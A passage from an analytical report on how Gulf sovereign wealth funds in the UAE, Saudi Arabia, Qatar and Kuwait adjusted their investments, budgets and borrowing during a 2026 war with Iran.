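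A cut in a growth forecast does not reduce ADIA's assets, and the funds have enough wealth to keep investing through a bad year. But they face pressure over where to invest. A government with damaged factories and empty hotels has stronger reasons than before to spend at home, and Al Jaber was openly making that argument by May.

### The talks about emergency dollars

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the UAE's message of calm is a Wall Street Journal report from April. *UAE in talks with U.S. for possible financial lifeline, WSJ says* (Mijares Torres, 2026) relayed it on 19 April: Khaled Mohamed Balama, the governor of the UAE's central bank, had raised the idea of a currency swap line in Washington the week before, in meetings with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Federal Reserve officials. Under a swap line, two countries exchange currencies and later reverse the exchange.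 Unnamed American officials told the Journal that the Emiratis had avoided the worst economic effects of the war but might still need a lifeline.

The UAE has $2 trillion in its funds, but it would still have reason to borrow dollars because it ties its currency, the dirham, to the dollar. Its central bank must therefore be ready to sell dollars at a fixed price to people who want to get out of dirhams. It has about $300 billion for this purpose, while bank customers hold about $1.5 trillion in deposits. If customers moved a fifth of that abroad in a panic, they could use up the reserves, though this is a rough estimate because some deposits are already in foreign currencies. The sovereign funds could help, but they would have to sell assets quickly.

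Donald Trump confirmed on 21 April that his administration was considering a currency swap. He linked it to the UAE's investment pledge, which he put at $1 trillion. He said he had got the Emiratis to invest, adding, "So, yeah, if I could help them, I would" (MEED's *Trump confirms UAE currency swap talks*). Al Otaiba responded the same day without denying the talks. He said that the UAE had no shortage of dollars and that any suggestion it needed outside financial backing "misreads the facts" (The National's *UAE economy highly resilient, ambassador to US says*, 2026).

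Bessent told senators the next day that many Gulf and Asian allies had asked for swap lines. He did not list them, but he said that a line would benefit the UAE and that "numerous other countries" had "also requested them", which suggests that the UAE had asked too. The Journal had reported days earlier that the Emiratis had made no formal request, so they may have asked informally. According to The National's *US Treasury Secretary says Gulf and Asian allies have requested swap lines* (2026), Bessent said that swap lines "prevent the sale of the US assets in a disorderly way", so he evidently thought forced sales by allies were possible enough to plan for.

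On 4 May, Trade Minister Thani Al Zeyoudi confirmed at a conference in Abu Dhabi that the UAE was discussing a currency swap line with the United States. "We have this discussion," he said. Khaleej Times' *UAE in talks with US for currency swap line to boost trade* (2026) reports that he said the United States offered such lines only to an "elite group" of five, that trade between the two countries had grown enough to justify one, and that it was "not about bailing out". He gave no size or date for the line.

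Some outside observers also thought the talks were about prestige. Ziad Daoud, an economist at Bloomberg Economics, called the request "a call for confidence, not a call for help", because the UAE wanted to join Britain, Japan and the others with permanent lines at the Federal Reserve. Axios' *Why Gulf countries are seeking dollar help* (2026) described the Gulf requests as more about politics than finances.

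But if status had been the only aim, the option under consideration was a poor way to get it. As Lichfield and Rajaobelina-Phipps (2026) explained in *What swap, Gulf?* on 29 April, the administration was considering a temporary swap through a Treasury fund, not a line from the Federal Reserve. That would have put the UAE in the company of Argentina, which received a $20 billion swap from the United States in 2025 to support its peso.

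The UAE was also offering support to Bahrain. On 8 April the two countries' central banks agreed a five-year currency swap worth 20 billion dirhams, or about $5.4 billion (Central Bank of the UAE's *CBUAE and CBB Sign AED 20 billion AED/BHD Currency Swap Agreement* (2026)). This suggests that the UAE was not about to run out of money, but it doesn't show that the country had enough dollars, because the UAE can create only dirhams.

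Precaution is the most plausible explanation for the talks. Balama's job was to prepare for a run on the currency even if he thought it unlikely, and a public American promise might have stopped one from starting. On 10 May The National (2026) was still discussing the swap line as a possibility. The talks show that by mid-April senior officials were less sure of the country's "capacity to absorb" any shock than the foreign ministry had sounded. They do not show that the UAE had changed its investment plans in March, and a swap would have made those plans easier to keep, since the funds would not have had to sell assets to raise dollars.

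### The June council meeting

Abu Dhabi's Investment Affairs Council is closer to the investment decisions than any of the officials who gave assurances abroad. It belongs to the emirate's Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs, which approves financial policy and oversees the funds. At a meeting on 22 June under Sheikh Tahnoon, the Investment Affairs Council reviewed the funds' results, their recent deals and the "projected investment direction and plans for the second half of the year", according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office (2026).

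Much of this was routine, as the council had held a very similar meeting by early July 2025. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, that meeting also covered first-quarter results and investment plans. The official 2026 account has more on economic forecasts and the coming half-year, as one would expect during a war.

The media office published no results, sums or decisions from the 2026 meeting, so it is unclear whether the council raised, cut or kept any budget. Its list of attendees omits Alsuwaidi, who attended in 2025. The minister, who assured AFP that the funds were still investing, may therefore have had less say in their plans than his title suggests.

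### Canada and the tennis sponsorships

Reuters had mentioned the UAE's $50 billion framework with Canada and Mubadala's tennis sponsorships as examples of commitments that a Gulf review might affect. Both remained in place, but only the tennis sponsorships had led to a new contract by the summer.

The Canadian framework dates from November 2025, when Prime Minister Mark Carney visited Abu Dhabi. The UAE government will invest "up to" $50 billion in energy, AI, logistics, mining and other industries, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. The wording sets no minimum. The funds had not yet chosen what to buy. Semafor's *UAE pledges $50B investment into Canada AI, energy* (2025) reported that they would visit Canada in early 2026 to start looking for deals, and the war began soon afterwards.

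Carney and the UAE's president discussed closer trade and investment during the war, according to the office of the Prime Minister of Canada. In late July, the two countries' trade ministers announced in Toronto that they had finished negotiating a trade agreement. Smith (2026) reported in *United Arab Emirates to invest in Canadian energy sector ‘very soon’* that Al Zeyoudi said there had been "very positive progress and negotiation and discussion" about Emirati funds investing in Canadian projects. He was still describing negotiations eight months after the launch. The war may have caused a delay, or it may simply take this long to find large projects worth buying, but there is no way to tell which without a schedule.

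Mubadala's sponsorship is much easier to judge. In early June the fund became the sole title sponsor of the professional tennis tournament in Washington, which was renamed the Mubadala DC Open. *Mubadala Becomes Exclusive Title Sponsor Of DC Open* (Dickens, 2026) reported that the new agreement runs for five years, through 2030. Mubadala also sponsors tournaments in Rio de Janeiro and Abu Dhabi. Only weeks earlier, Saudi Arabia's PIF had said it would stop funding the LIV Golf tour. A tennis tournament costs very little next to a $50 billion framework, and one in the American capital is useful advertising for a government seeking support there. But Mubadala signed this contract three months into the war, when it could have reduced its role without breaking any promise.

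## Saudi Arabia: an unnamed source's assurance and a new fund strategy

The Saudi assurance of 11 March, that the war was not expected to change PIF's long-term plans, came from one unnamed person who spoke to Mills and colleagues. This is weaker evidence than the UAE's statement, because a ministry that puts its name to a claim will look bad if the claim proves false. The Saudi source risked very little and could have been anyone from a minister to a press adviser. However, the Saudi assurance was about a particular fund, while the UAE's statement did not mention any.

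PIF was already revising its long-term plans when the war began. *Saudi Arabia plans to refocus $925 billion fund after gigaproject delays* (Saba and Maccioni, 2025) reported in October 2025 that the kingdom was preparing to move the fund away from "gigaprojects", enormous property developments such as the desert city of Neom. In February 2026 PIF presented a new five-year strategy to investors in Riyadh. According to L'Orient Today, it favoured industry, minerals, AI and tourism, and scaled back some of the most expensive projects. The Saudi source therefore ruled out only the war as a reason for changing the plans.

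The unnamed Gulf official told Reuters in March that a review of fund strategies "has already started". PIF had by then been reviewing its strategy for months. If Saudi Arabia was one of the three states, the official may partly have been describing a process that the war did not cause. That is speculation, but it would explain how a Saudi review could be under way so soon after the first air strikes.

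According to EnterpriseAM, PIF's governor, Yasir al-Rumayyan, told an investment summit in Miami in late March that PIF remained committed to its investments around the world and that "we measure our returns not in quarters but in decades." He runs the fund and spoke on the record, so his assurance should count for more than one from an anonymous source or a foreign ministry. However, he was speaking in the country that expected the most Saudi money, and a fund can stay committed to its existing investments without making new ones.

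In June he said that international investments would continue under a strategy that, in the headline of Zawya's *PIF chief*, "brings world to Saudi Arabia". Arabisk London's *2026–2030 Strategy of PIF on KSA's New Priorities*, citing Reuters, adds that he expected foreign assets to grow in dollar terms while their share of the fund fell, which is possible only if the whole fund grows.

### The strategy for 2026 to 2030

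PIF's board, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs, approved the strategy in mid-April, about six weeks into the war. The fund published a fuller version on 12 August. The Public Investment Fund's *PIF Strategy 2026 — 2030* (2026) calls the period the "Value Realization Phase". PIF spent the previous five years founding companies and starting projects, and now wants to earn more from what it owns.

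The strategy divides the fund's investments into three portfolios, two of which invest abroad. The Vision Portfolio is for the Saudi economy and covers six groups of activities: tourism and entertainment, urban development, advanced manufacturing (including AI), industry and logistics, clean energy and water, and Neom. The Strategic Portfolio manages PIF's stakes in the kingdom's most important companies and makes large foreign investments in areas such as new technology and energy. The Financial Portfolio invests in global markets, mainly for returns.

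This strategy would allow much of what the Gulf official described in March. PIF plans to sell "non-strategic assets" to private investors, and it will move money between projects "where priorities evolve or conditions change". That wording is so broad that the fund could cancel a project because of the war and still say it was following its plan.

EnterpriseAM's *PIF has a new strategy* described the strategy mainly as an appeal to private companies to invest alongside the fund, because the state could no longer pay for the kingdom's transformation alone. Robert Mogielnicki of the Arab Gulf States Institute wrote in *The PIF's 2026-30 Strategy Emerges Amid Heightened Regional Tensions, Uncertainty* that most of the priorities were familiar. He argued that the war had made some of them more important, especially logistics, water and energy infrastructure, and that PIF would probably adjust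 the strategy again.

Neom shows how much the plans had already changed. The strategy prioritizes ports, a manufacturing zone, green hydrogen and AI facilities there, and leaves out The Line, the city between two mirrored walls that was once Neom's best-known project. Planners had wanted The Line to run for 106 miles, but Fortune (2026) reported in June that the first phase would be 1.5 miles long.

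### A foreign share already near 20 percent

AGSI reports that PIF aims to direct around 80 percent of its investments to Saudi Arabia, up from a target of 70 percent for 2021 to 2025. Many news reports presented this as a cut in the foreign share from 30 percent to 20 percent, which could suggest that PIF was about to bring home a third of its foreign money.

The fund's accounts show that it had no need to. At the end of 2025 its foreign investments were worth 663 billion riyals ($177 billion) out of 3,396 billion ($906 billion), or 19.5 percent, according to Public Investment Fund's *PIF delivers strong revenue and profit growth in 2025* (2026). A year earlier the share had been only about 17 percent. (The figure of $1.15 trillion that MEED gives for PIF's assets in 2024 is a different measure, the consolidated balance sheet, which includes money that customers have deposited with PIF's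 banks.)

The 30 percent was a record from 2020. By late 2024 the share was down to 21 percent, and al-Rumayyan was already telling a conference in Riyadh that it would fall to as little as 18 percent, according to The Daily Upside. The share fell mainly because the rest of the fund grew, rather than because PIF sold foreign assets. The value of those assets barely changed during 2024, while PIF's holdings of Saudi shares grew by more than half, largely because the government gave it more of Aramco, the state oil company.

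In 2025, by contrast, foreign investments rose by 12 percent while the Saudi portfolio lost 6 percent of its value. Al-Eqtisadiah's *كيف توزعت استثمارات PIF السعودي بنهاية 2025؟* (2026), a Saudi newspaper's breakdown of the accounts, notes that the foreign share rose after three years of decline. PIF credits "targeted investments" for the growth abroad. Tim Callen of AGSI, who in March had doubted that Saudi Arabia would review its American investments, links the growth to global share prices. Either way, the foreign share is a poor guide to the fund's decisions, because it changes whenever the Saudi stock market moves.

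The new target mostly limits how much PIF can add abroad, and the limit depends on how large the fund becomes.

| Size of the fund | Foreign assets at 20 percent | Foreign assets at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $906 billion, as at the end of 2025 | $181 billion | $272 billion |
| $2.67 trillion, PIF's goal for 2030 | $534 billion | $801 billion |

At its present size, PIF could add about $4 billion to its foreign assets before reaching 20 percent, compared with $95 billion under a 30 percent limit. The difference is a loss for foreign companies and governments hoping for Saudi money, though PIF had not been using the extra room. According to EnterpriseAM, it had aimed for a foreign share of 24 percent by the end of 2025 but fell more than four percentage points short.

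If PIF reached the 2030 goal that Semafor (2025) reported in August, it could triple its foreign assets and still meet the 20 percent target. But to reach that goal it would have to grow by about 24 percent a year, and in 2025 it shrank by 1 percent. If the fund stays roughly the same size, al-Rumayyan's forecast cannot come true, because foreign assets could grow only by becoming a larger share of the fund. The published strategy contains no percentage for foreign investment, so PIF could also miss the target without formally changing anything.

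### LIV Golf and the opera gift

The most visible Saudi withdrawal of 2026 was from LIV Golf, the professional tour PIF founded in 2021 to compete with the American PGA Tour. In the spring PIF said it would stop funding LIV because the expense was "no longer consistent with the current phase of PIF's investment strategy". The tour filed for bankruptcy in September.

Doubts about LIV Golf's future predated the war. The Circuit's *Saudi sovereign fund mulls LIV Golf's future after $5B in losses* (2026) appeared on 15 January, six weeks before the war, when PIF had already put nearly $5 billion into the tour. That spending was reason enough to stop funding it, even without a war. PIF dropped this expensive foreign sports venture within three months of the first air strikes, so the timing alone makes the decision look like a result of the March review. The war may have brought the decision forward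 by making the state's income less certain, but PIF did not give it as a reason.

Cutting LIV was also politically awkward, because Donald Trump was one of its biggest fans and his golf resorts hosted several of its tournaments. If the Saudi government had cared only about pleasing Washington, it would probably have funded another season.

Saudi Arabia also withdrew a $200 million gift to the Metropolitan Opera in New York, the closest of the visible cutbacks to a simple pledge reversal. Gifts are an obvious early saving for any government short of cash, because a donor can cancel one without finding a buyer or giving up a financial return. The sum equals about 0.02 percent of PIF's assets, so it helps little in judging what will happen to the kingdom's investments.

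Sport inside the kingdom was also disrupted. PIF cancelled its snooker tournament, the Saudi Arabia Snooker Masters. Golf Channel reported that the war stopped the year's Formula 1 race in Saudi Arabia, but that was a safety problem rather than a sponsor running out of money.

### Electronic Arts, the World Cup and new American stakes

PIF kept its largest American deal. In September 2025 it had backed a $55 billion buyout of the video game company Electronic Arts, funded partly with borrowed money. The law firm Steptoe saw the deal as part of a new focus on American media. PIF had agreed to it five months before the war and would have found it hard to withdraw, so going ahead mainly shows that it was not desperate for cash.

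PIF's deals after the war began are better evidence. According to Bumfrey (2026), a blog, the fund's gaming company, Savvy Games, agreed in March to buy the mobile games maker Moonton from China's ByteDance for $6 billion. Chinese regulators approved the purchase in November. After publishing its strategy in August, PIF signed a $7 billion deal to develop theme parks in France and began to consider buying Unity Software, an American company worth perhaps $25 billion.

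These details come from an article in The Economist, which an aggregator republished as ChinaTechNews' *Saudi Arabia's $1trn wealth pot suffers an identity crisis* (2026). According to the article, PIF's stakes in three American companies, Electronic Arts, SpaceX and Paramount, made up about 10 percent of the fund. That is about $91 billion, or half of what PIF held abroad at the end of 2025. PIF already owned some Electronic Arts shares, so not all of that was new. If half of it was new, and PIF paid by moving money from elsewhere in the fund, the foreign share would rise to about 24 percent. PIF would then have exceeded its new target within months of publishing the strategy.

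Callen objects that these purchases do nothing to create jobs in Saudi Arabia, which is supposed to be the fund's purpose. That is a fair criticism of PIF's strategy. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the war was forcing the fund to retreat from the United States.

PIF also remained a partner of the 2026 football World Cup, one of the sponsorships Reuters mentioned in March. The tournament began three months after the Reuters report, so dropping out would have saved little and caused much embarrassment. Saudi Arabia will also host the World Cup in 2034 and needs to stay on good terms with the organisers. A sponsorship contract up for renewal in 2027 or 2028 would be a better test of whether the fund is cutting back.

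PIF did sell some large holdings, mostly at home. It sold 70 percent of the football club Al-Hilal to a conglomerate run by Saudi royals for $224 million, and 49 percent of Humain, its AI company, to Aramco for $2.6 billion. PIF owns part of both buyers. Sales like these raise cash for the fund, but much of the money moves between Saudi institutions, and the sales do not reduce what the kingdom has invested abroad.

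### Losses from before the war

PIF's finances had been getting worse for at least two years. Callen calculates that the fund lost 2.2 percent on its investments in 2024 and 4.4 percent in 2025. Over those two years, it wrote down the value of its assets by nearly $30 billion, while global stock markets rose by more than 40 percent.

His figures are estimates, and he has revised them. In an earlier article for AGSI, he put the 2024 return close to zero. But PIF's own numbers also suggest a loss in 2025. The fund used to report an average return of more than 7 percent a year since September 2017, and now reports 5.8 percent. If the older figure ran to the end of 2024, $100 invested at the start would have grown to at least $163 by then. At 5.8 percent a year, it would have been worth only $159 at the end of 2025, a loss of at least 2.5 percent for the year.

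PIF nevertheless announced that its net profit had more than doubled, to $17 billion. Both results can be right because net profit includes the earnings of companies that PIF controls, such as banks, but leaves out some changes in the value of its shareholdings. With these and similar items included, the accounts show a loss of 45 billion riyals ($12 billion) for 2025, after one of 140 billion riyals ($37 billion) for 2024.

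The comparison with global stock markets is a little unfair to PIF's managers. In AGSI's *Evaluating the PIF's Financial Performance and New Strategic Direction* (2026), Callen attributes the negative return in 2025 largely to the Saudi stock market, and a fund whose job is to hold the kingdom's biggest companies cannot easily avoid exposure to that market. The impairments reflect worse on the managers because they include PIF's own projects. MEED reported that profit fell by 60 percent in 2024, which PIF blamed on changed plans and rising project costs. The fund also cut $8 billion from the value of its five largest developments that year.

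PIF was also receiving less money from the government. Much of its earlier growth came from the state's transfer of 16 percent of Aramco, worth around $320 billion. With no more transfers on that scale, the fund borrowed. Its debt grew by about a quarter in 2025 to nearly $200 billion, or 21 percent of its assets. The consultancy Bain considers 10 to 15 percent typical for large sovereign funds.

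PIF had responded by cutting back well before February 2026. In the third quarter of 2025 it sold out of almost a dozen American companies, reducing the value of its US-listed shares to the lowest since 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi PIF's US Stock Holdings Decline to 2021 Low* (2025). Over the whole year its US-listed holdings fell from $27 billion in 62 companies to $13 billion in five, though Callen notes that it may have moved some of the shares to other companies it owns. It also increased its cash and similar holdings by 64 percent to 133 billion riyals (about $35 billion). Callen had argued in 2025 that PIF should go further and extend its review of Neom to other large projects.

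Without the war between Iran and the United States, PIF would probably still have dropped LIV Golf, shrunk The Line and adopted a strategy much like the one it published. The war could have changed how quickly PIF did these things and how much money it had left for everything else.

### What the war added

Saudi Arabia was better placed than most of its neighbours because it could export oil without using the Strait of Hormuz. Its East-West pipeline runs from the oilfields near the Gulf to Yanbu, a port on the Red Sea. At full capacity the pipeline can carry around 7 million barrels a day, although refineries on the Red Sea coast need some of that.

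The advantage is large when prices are high. In the earlier invented example, the state normally earned $7,000 from 100 barrels. At $110 a barrel, it would earn $3,300 if it could export 30 barrels and $7,700 if it could export 70. Aramco's profit in the first quarter of 2026 was 26 percent higher than a year before, though only the last month of that quarter was during the war. Its board approved a base dividend of $21.9 billion for the quarter, and PIF's 16 percent stake would entitle it to about $3.5 billion.

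Fortune reported in June that the blockade had reduced Saudi oil exports despite the pipeline, after years of lower prices, and that the war had given PIF "fresh urgency" to concentrate on profitable investments. The kingdom also had large bills it could not postpone, since it must be ready for the Expo 2030 world fair and the 2034 World Cup whatever happens to its income.

The Red Sea route became riskier in July, when Yemen's Houthis joined the fighting. Tankers sailing from Yanbu to Asia normally pass the Yemeni coast, and those that turn north through Egypt instead face a much longer voyage. In October, Houthi attacks on Riyadh's airport forced the cancellation of the Future Investment Initiative, the annual conference where PIF seeks foreign investors. On 19 November, Houthi missiles damaged the fund's headquarters.

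These attacks probably threaten the new strategy more than the loss of oil income does. PIF wants private and foreign investors to take over part of the cost of developing the kingdom, but even before the attacks, many of its sales went to Saudi buyers because foreigners showed little interest. If investors stay away, the fund will have to pay for more of its domestic projects itself, sell more assets or leave more projects unfinished. Its foreign holdings would then be an obvious source of money, though the strategy does not require it to sell them.

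## Qatar and Kuwait: no comment and heavier losses

Unlike Saudi Arabia and the UAE, Qatar and Kuwait had no export route that avoided the Strait of Hormuz. An attack in the first week of the war stopped Qatar's production of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas chilled into a liquid for shipping. Strikes did lasting damage to the gas complex at Ras Laffan. Maher and Abouhassira (2026) reported in *Qatar budget deficit hits $2.83bln as oil, gas revenue drops* that Iranian attacks had knocked out 17 percent of the country's LNG export capacity and that repairs would probably take three to five years.

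Kuwait's state oil company cut production from about 2.6 million barrels a day to 500,000 in mid-March, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Kuwait 'AA-/A-1+' Ratings Affirmed; Outlook Stable* (2026). Alhurra's *War Opens the Gulf's 'Vaults of the Future'* reports that the country exported no crude oil in April, for the first time since 1991.

The two governments that gave Reuters no comment on 11 March therefore had the strongest financial reasons of the four to review their investments.

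### Forecasts and results

On 8 April the World Bank forecast that Kuwait's economy would shrink by 6.4 percent in 2026 and Qatar's by 5.7 percent. It had previously forecast growth of 2.6 percent for Kuwait and 5.3 percent for Qatar, according to The National's *World Bank expects Middle East economic growth to slow* (2026). The bank still expected growth of 3.1 percent in Saudi Arabia and 2.4 percent in the UAE, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE can absorb spending pressure, recover quickly from short conflict*.

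The World Bank changed its forecasts little in June. EnterpriseAM's *Saudi to outgrow Gulf despite a downgrade, World Bank* (2026) lists the new figures. They assumed that the disruption would taper off by the end of 2026, according to ANBA's *Middle East* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Hormuz Shock Hits Gulf Economies, Saudi Arabia Takes Center Stage in 2026* reports that the bank attributed the contractions in Qatar and Kuwait to damaged energy facilities, blocked shipping and pressure to spend more on defence.

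Goldman Sachs made projections for a worse case, a prolonged conflict. *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites them without giving a date or a length for the war, so they are hard to compare closely with the World Bank's.

| State | World Bank, April | World Bank, June | Goldman Sachs, prolonged conflict | What happened in 2026 |
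|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | −5.7% | −5.7% | As much as −14% | −7.0% in the first quarter |
| Kuwait | −6.4% | −6.3% | As much as −14% | No crude exports in April |
| Saudi Arabia | +3.1% | +3.1% | About −3% | About −4.8% in the second quarter |
| UAE | +2.4% | +2.4% | About −5% | +0.4% in the first half, −2.1% in the second quarter |

The Qatari result in the last column comes from 金融界's *卡塔尔发布一季度经济数据，GDP同比萎缩7%，油气产业下滑25.8%* (2026), a Chinese financial site's machine-written summary of official data. According to the summary, GDP shrank by 7 percent and oil and gas output fell by 25.8 percent, while the rest of the economy grew by 3.5 percent. Gulf Times' *Qatar's non-hydrocarbon GDP grows by 3.5% YoY in Q1 2026* (2026) also gives the 3.5 percent figure. The three numbers are consistent if oil and gas make up about 36 percent of Qatar's output, which is plausible.

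Given that share, if the rest of the economy grew by 3 percent over the year, oil and gas output would have to fall by about 21 percent to produce the World Bank's contraction and by about 44 percent to produce Goldman's. Oil and gas had already fallen by more than 21 percent in the first quarter, which included only one month of war, so the World Bank was probably too optimistic about Qatar. However, the country's planning council reported that output began to improve gradually in the third quarter, according to Al-Sharq's *المجلس الوطني للتخطيط* (2026).

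Forecasters disagreed much more about Kuwait than about Qatar. In April the IMF expected Kuwait's economy to shrink by only 0.6 percent, a tenth of the World Bank's figure, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *IMF sees Kuwait economy contracting 0.6% in 2026*. The IMF's forecast for Qatar, a contraction of 8.6 percent, was worse than the World Bank's (EnterpriseAM, 2026). Salaam Gateway's *MENA economies to shrink 0.5% this year, before sharp uptick in 2027* (2026) reports that a later IMF update forecast sharp contractions in both countries, followed by growth of more than 10 percent in each in 2027.

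Saudi Arabia and the UAE also did worse than the World Bank had expected. Deloitte's *MEcon July 2026 Edition* (2026) attributes the Saudi contraction to disrupted crude exports, and The Peninsula's *UAE economy grows 0.4 pct in H1 2026, contracts 2.1 pct* (2026) reports the Emirati results. One quarter may not reflect the full year, but the gap between these two countries and Qatar and Kuwait was narrower than it had looked in April. That slightly weakens any attempt to use the size of the losses to guess which three states the unnamed official meant.

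### Al-Ansari's remarks of 17 March

Qatar's finance ministry had not answered Reuters, but six days later the foreign ministry's spokesman, Majed al-Ansari, publicly discussed the war's consequences on an online panel, DW reported. "There will be an effect," he said. He expected economic hardship and less trust in the Gulf's stability, and said "we will be quite busy" with rebuilding, stronger defences and the regional crisis.

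The UAE foreign ministry's statement and Al-Ansari's sound very different, but they don't contradict each other. The ministry did not mention what the war was costing or deny that it would be expensive, and Al-Ansari did not name any investment that Qatar would cut.

Al-Ansari had a reason to sound worried, since his warning to other countries about the Gulf "pulling investments" would otherwise have been less persuasive. His admission did Qatar very little harm, so there is less reason to give it the extra trust that people tend to place in admissions because they usually hurt the speaker. It is credible because of the budget figures that the finance ministry published afterwards.

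### The gas shutdown and Qatar's budget

In *Qatar State Budget 2026*, Qatar's Ministry of Finance planned for a full-year deficit of 21.8 billion riyals (about $6 billion). The deficit exceeded that amount in the first half of the year.

| Billion riyals | Revenue | Spending | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 37.8 | 48.1 | 10.3 |
| Second quarter | 25.6 | 46.8 | 21.2 |
| Third quarter | 17.1 | 39.9 | 22.8 |
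| Nine months | 80.5 | 134.8 | 54.3 |
| Original budget, full year | 199.0 | 220.8 | 21.8 |

Qatar ran a budget deficit of 21.2 billion riyals in the second quarter of 2026 (Qatar News Agency, *State Budget Posts QAR 21.2 Billion Deficit in Q2 2026*, 2026). In the third quarter the deficit was 22.8 billion riyals, and oil and gas revenue was 10.7 billion (The Peninsula, *State budget posts QR22.8 billion deficit in Q3 2026*, 2026). That revenue, the state's main income, had been 43.4 billion a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Executive Summary The Third Quarter of 2025*. It fell by three quarters even though oil was much more expensive. European gas customers faced cancelled deliveries into early November, according to Euronews' *Qatar's budget deficit more than doubles amid LNG disruption* (2026).

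The deficit would have been larger if Qatar had spent what it planned. Three quarters of the annual budget comes to 165.6 billion riyals, and the government spent 31 billion less than that. The Financial Times had reported that Doha told some government bodies to cut their budgets by as much as 30 percent and turned to its sovereign fund to help keep the economy stable. A foreign ministry spokesman disputed the newspaper's figures. According to Alhurra, he said the 30 percent applied only to operating expenses and that salaries and capital spending were exempt.

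The finance ministry's figures don't quite fit that. Current spending other than salaries and spending on major capital projects each fell by about 21 percent between the second quarter and the third. Capital spending is uneven because the government pays contractors as they finish stages of work, so one quarter's drop may mean nothing. But if the drop continues, Qatar will have been postponing projects as well as saving on running costs.

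The credit rating agency S&P said that Qatar was covering its 2026 deficit by borrowing and drawing down assets. The government did not necessarily take money out of QIA. S&P counted QIA's holdings among the state's liquid assets, along with a separate budget stabilisation fund and the central bank's reserves. A government would normally use the fund and the reserves first because it can get at them without selling investments.

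### QIA's American plans, the Egyptian coast and Formula 1

The deficit for the first nine months is about $15 billion, or 3 percent of QIA's estimated $524 billion in assets. Qatar could afford that for many years. QIA's $500 billion American pledge would be harder to afford, at $50 billion a year for ten years.

If QIA earned 7 percent a year on its assets, it would make about $37 billion, less than the $50 billion a year it plans to invest in the United States. If the government also covered its whole $15 billion deficit from those earnings, QIA would have $22 billion left to invest in all countries, including Qatar. It could still invest $50 billion a year in the United States by borrowing or by selling assets elsewhere, and large gas surpluses after the war would help. But the plan depended on those surpluses even before the war, and Qatar now has to wait longer for them.

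QIA kept making deals after the fighting began. QIA, PIF and Mubadala together made almost $25 billion of new investments in the first quarter, according to Global SWF data published by Semafor, but two of those three months were peaceful, so the total is a poor guide to QIA's wartime plans. Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, confirmed that its $20 billion data centre partnership with QIA would go ahead, which CSIS took as a sign that long-term sovereign money was not retreating. The confirmation suggests that QIA was keeping to a large commitment, but the venture serves Qatar's own AI ambitions, so it is weak evidence about QIA's investments in the United States.

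One of the two Qatari deals that Mills and colleagues mentioned in March was Qatari Diar's $30 billion development in Egypt. Qatari Diar signed it only in 2025, and a developer can spread a project of that size over many years, so it could save a great deal of money in 2026 and 2027 by building more slowly, without cancelling anything or changing the headline figure. Qatar would also have a diplomatic reason not to cancel. Gulf states have rescued neighbours in financial trouble with large packages, a practice researchers call "bailout diplomacy", and DW gives Egypt as an example.

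The other was Qatar Airways' sponsorship of Formula 1, which runs through 2027. The sponsor is an airline, not QIA, and the war hit aviation immediately. The airline's marketing budget would be a natural place to look if Qatar wanted to save money on sport. But the contract still covered two seasons when Reuters reported, and the airline would probably have had to pay to leave early. It can instead decline to renew, and a decision in 2027 not to renew would be a much better indication of Qatar's priorities than the survival of the existing contract.

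### Kuwait's two funds

KIA manages two funds. The General Reserve Fund is the government's treasury, which receives state revenue and pays for state spending, and most of the assets it could sell are in Kuwait. The Future Generations Fund, which dates from 1976, holds most of KIA's roughly $1 trillion and invests mainly abroad.

S&P Global Ratings notes that the Future Generations Fund has grown since 2018 almost entirely by reinvesting its own returns. The finance ministry transferred money to it only once in that period, a small sum in 2023, so the fund had hardly any state transfers to lose when oil exports stopped. In May, S&P still expected KIA's assets to grow every year to 2029.

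The General Reserve Fund is much more exposed, because about 90 percent of government revenue depends on oil. Kuwait was also short of money before the war, which affected only the last month of the fiscal year that ended on 31 March 2026. The deficit for that year was 7.1 billion dinars ($23.1 billion), 13.2 percent more than the year before, according to Xinhua's *Kuwait's actual budget deficit widens 13.2 pct in 2025-2026 fiscal year* (2026).

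That deficit makes Kuwait look poorer than it is, because the budget excludes the Future Generations Fund's earnings. A 5 percent return on $1 trillion would be $50 billion, more than twice the deficit. The treasury keeps running low because, until September 2026, the law barred the government from using most of the country's wealth.

### Borrowing first, then opening the savings

In the first months of the war, Kuwait relied mainly on borrowing and its treasury. A March 2025 law had allowed it to borrow again, up to 30 billion dinars (about $98 billion), and in October 2025 it sold $11.25 billion of bonds, its first since 2017. In March 2026 it raised another $2.15 billion through a private sale of three-year notes. S&P Global Ratings assumed on 18 March, and again in May, that the government would cover its deficit with debt and money from the General Reserve Fund.

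On 15 March, four days after the Reuters report, Kuwait's finance minister authorised KIA and the central bank to borrow on the ministry's behalf, as Arab Times' *MoF decree empowers KIA, CBK to secure state funding* (2026) describes. The ministry had given the same two institutions a similar authorisation in May 2025, according to Arab News' *Kuwait authorizes Investment Authority to borrow abroad, central bank to borrow domestically* (2025), so the March decision may have been routine rather than a result of the review. In August KIA signed a $4.25 billion loan, as Jivraj (2026) reported in *Kuwait Investment Authority signs $4.25bn loan with lenders*. KIA could have been borrowing for the state, for its own investments or for both.

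S&P thought in May that the General Reserve Fund had enough cash, and that only a prolonged loss of oil revenue would put it under strain. By September the government was evidently less comfortable. A decree published on 1 September allowed it to borrow from the Future Generations Fund to support the General Reserve Fund. Xinhua's *Kuwait allows borrowing from sovereign fund for state finances* (2026) sets out the conditions:

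- The cabinet must approve each loan, with its purpose, return and repayment schedule.
- Loans in any year cannot exceed the fund's average annual return over the previous five audited years.
- All outstanding loans together cannot exceed 10 percent of the fund's net assets.
- The state must give repayment priority when it receives revenue, and only a new law can reduce or cancel a loan.

These limits still leave room for very large loans. If the Future Generations Fund holds $900 billion and has earned 5 percent a year, the government could borrow $45 billion in a year and $90 billion altogether. S&P's forecast for the deficit in the fiscal year to March 2027 was $28 billion, so the decree could cover about three years of such deficits without any other borrowing. (The $900 billion and the 5 percent are assumptions, since Kuwait discloses little about the fund.)

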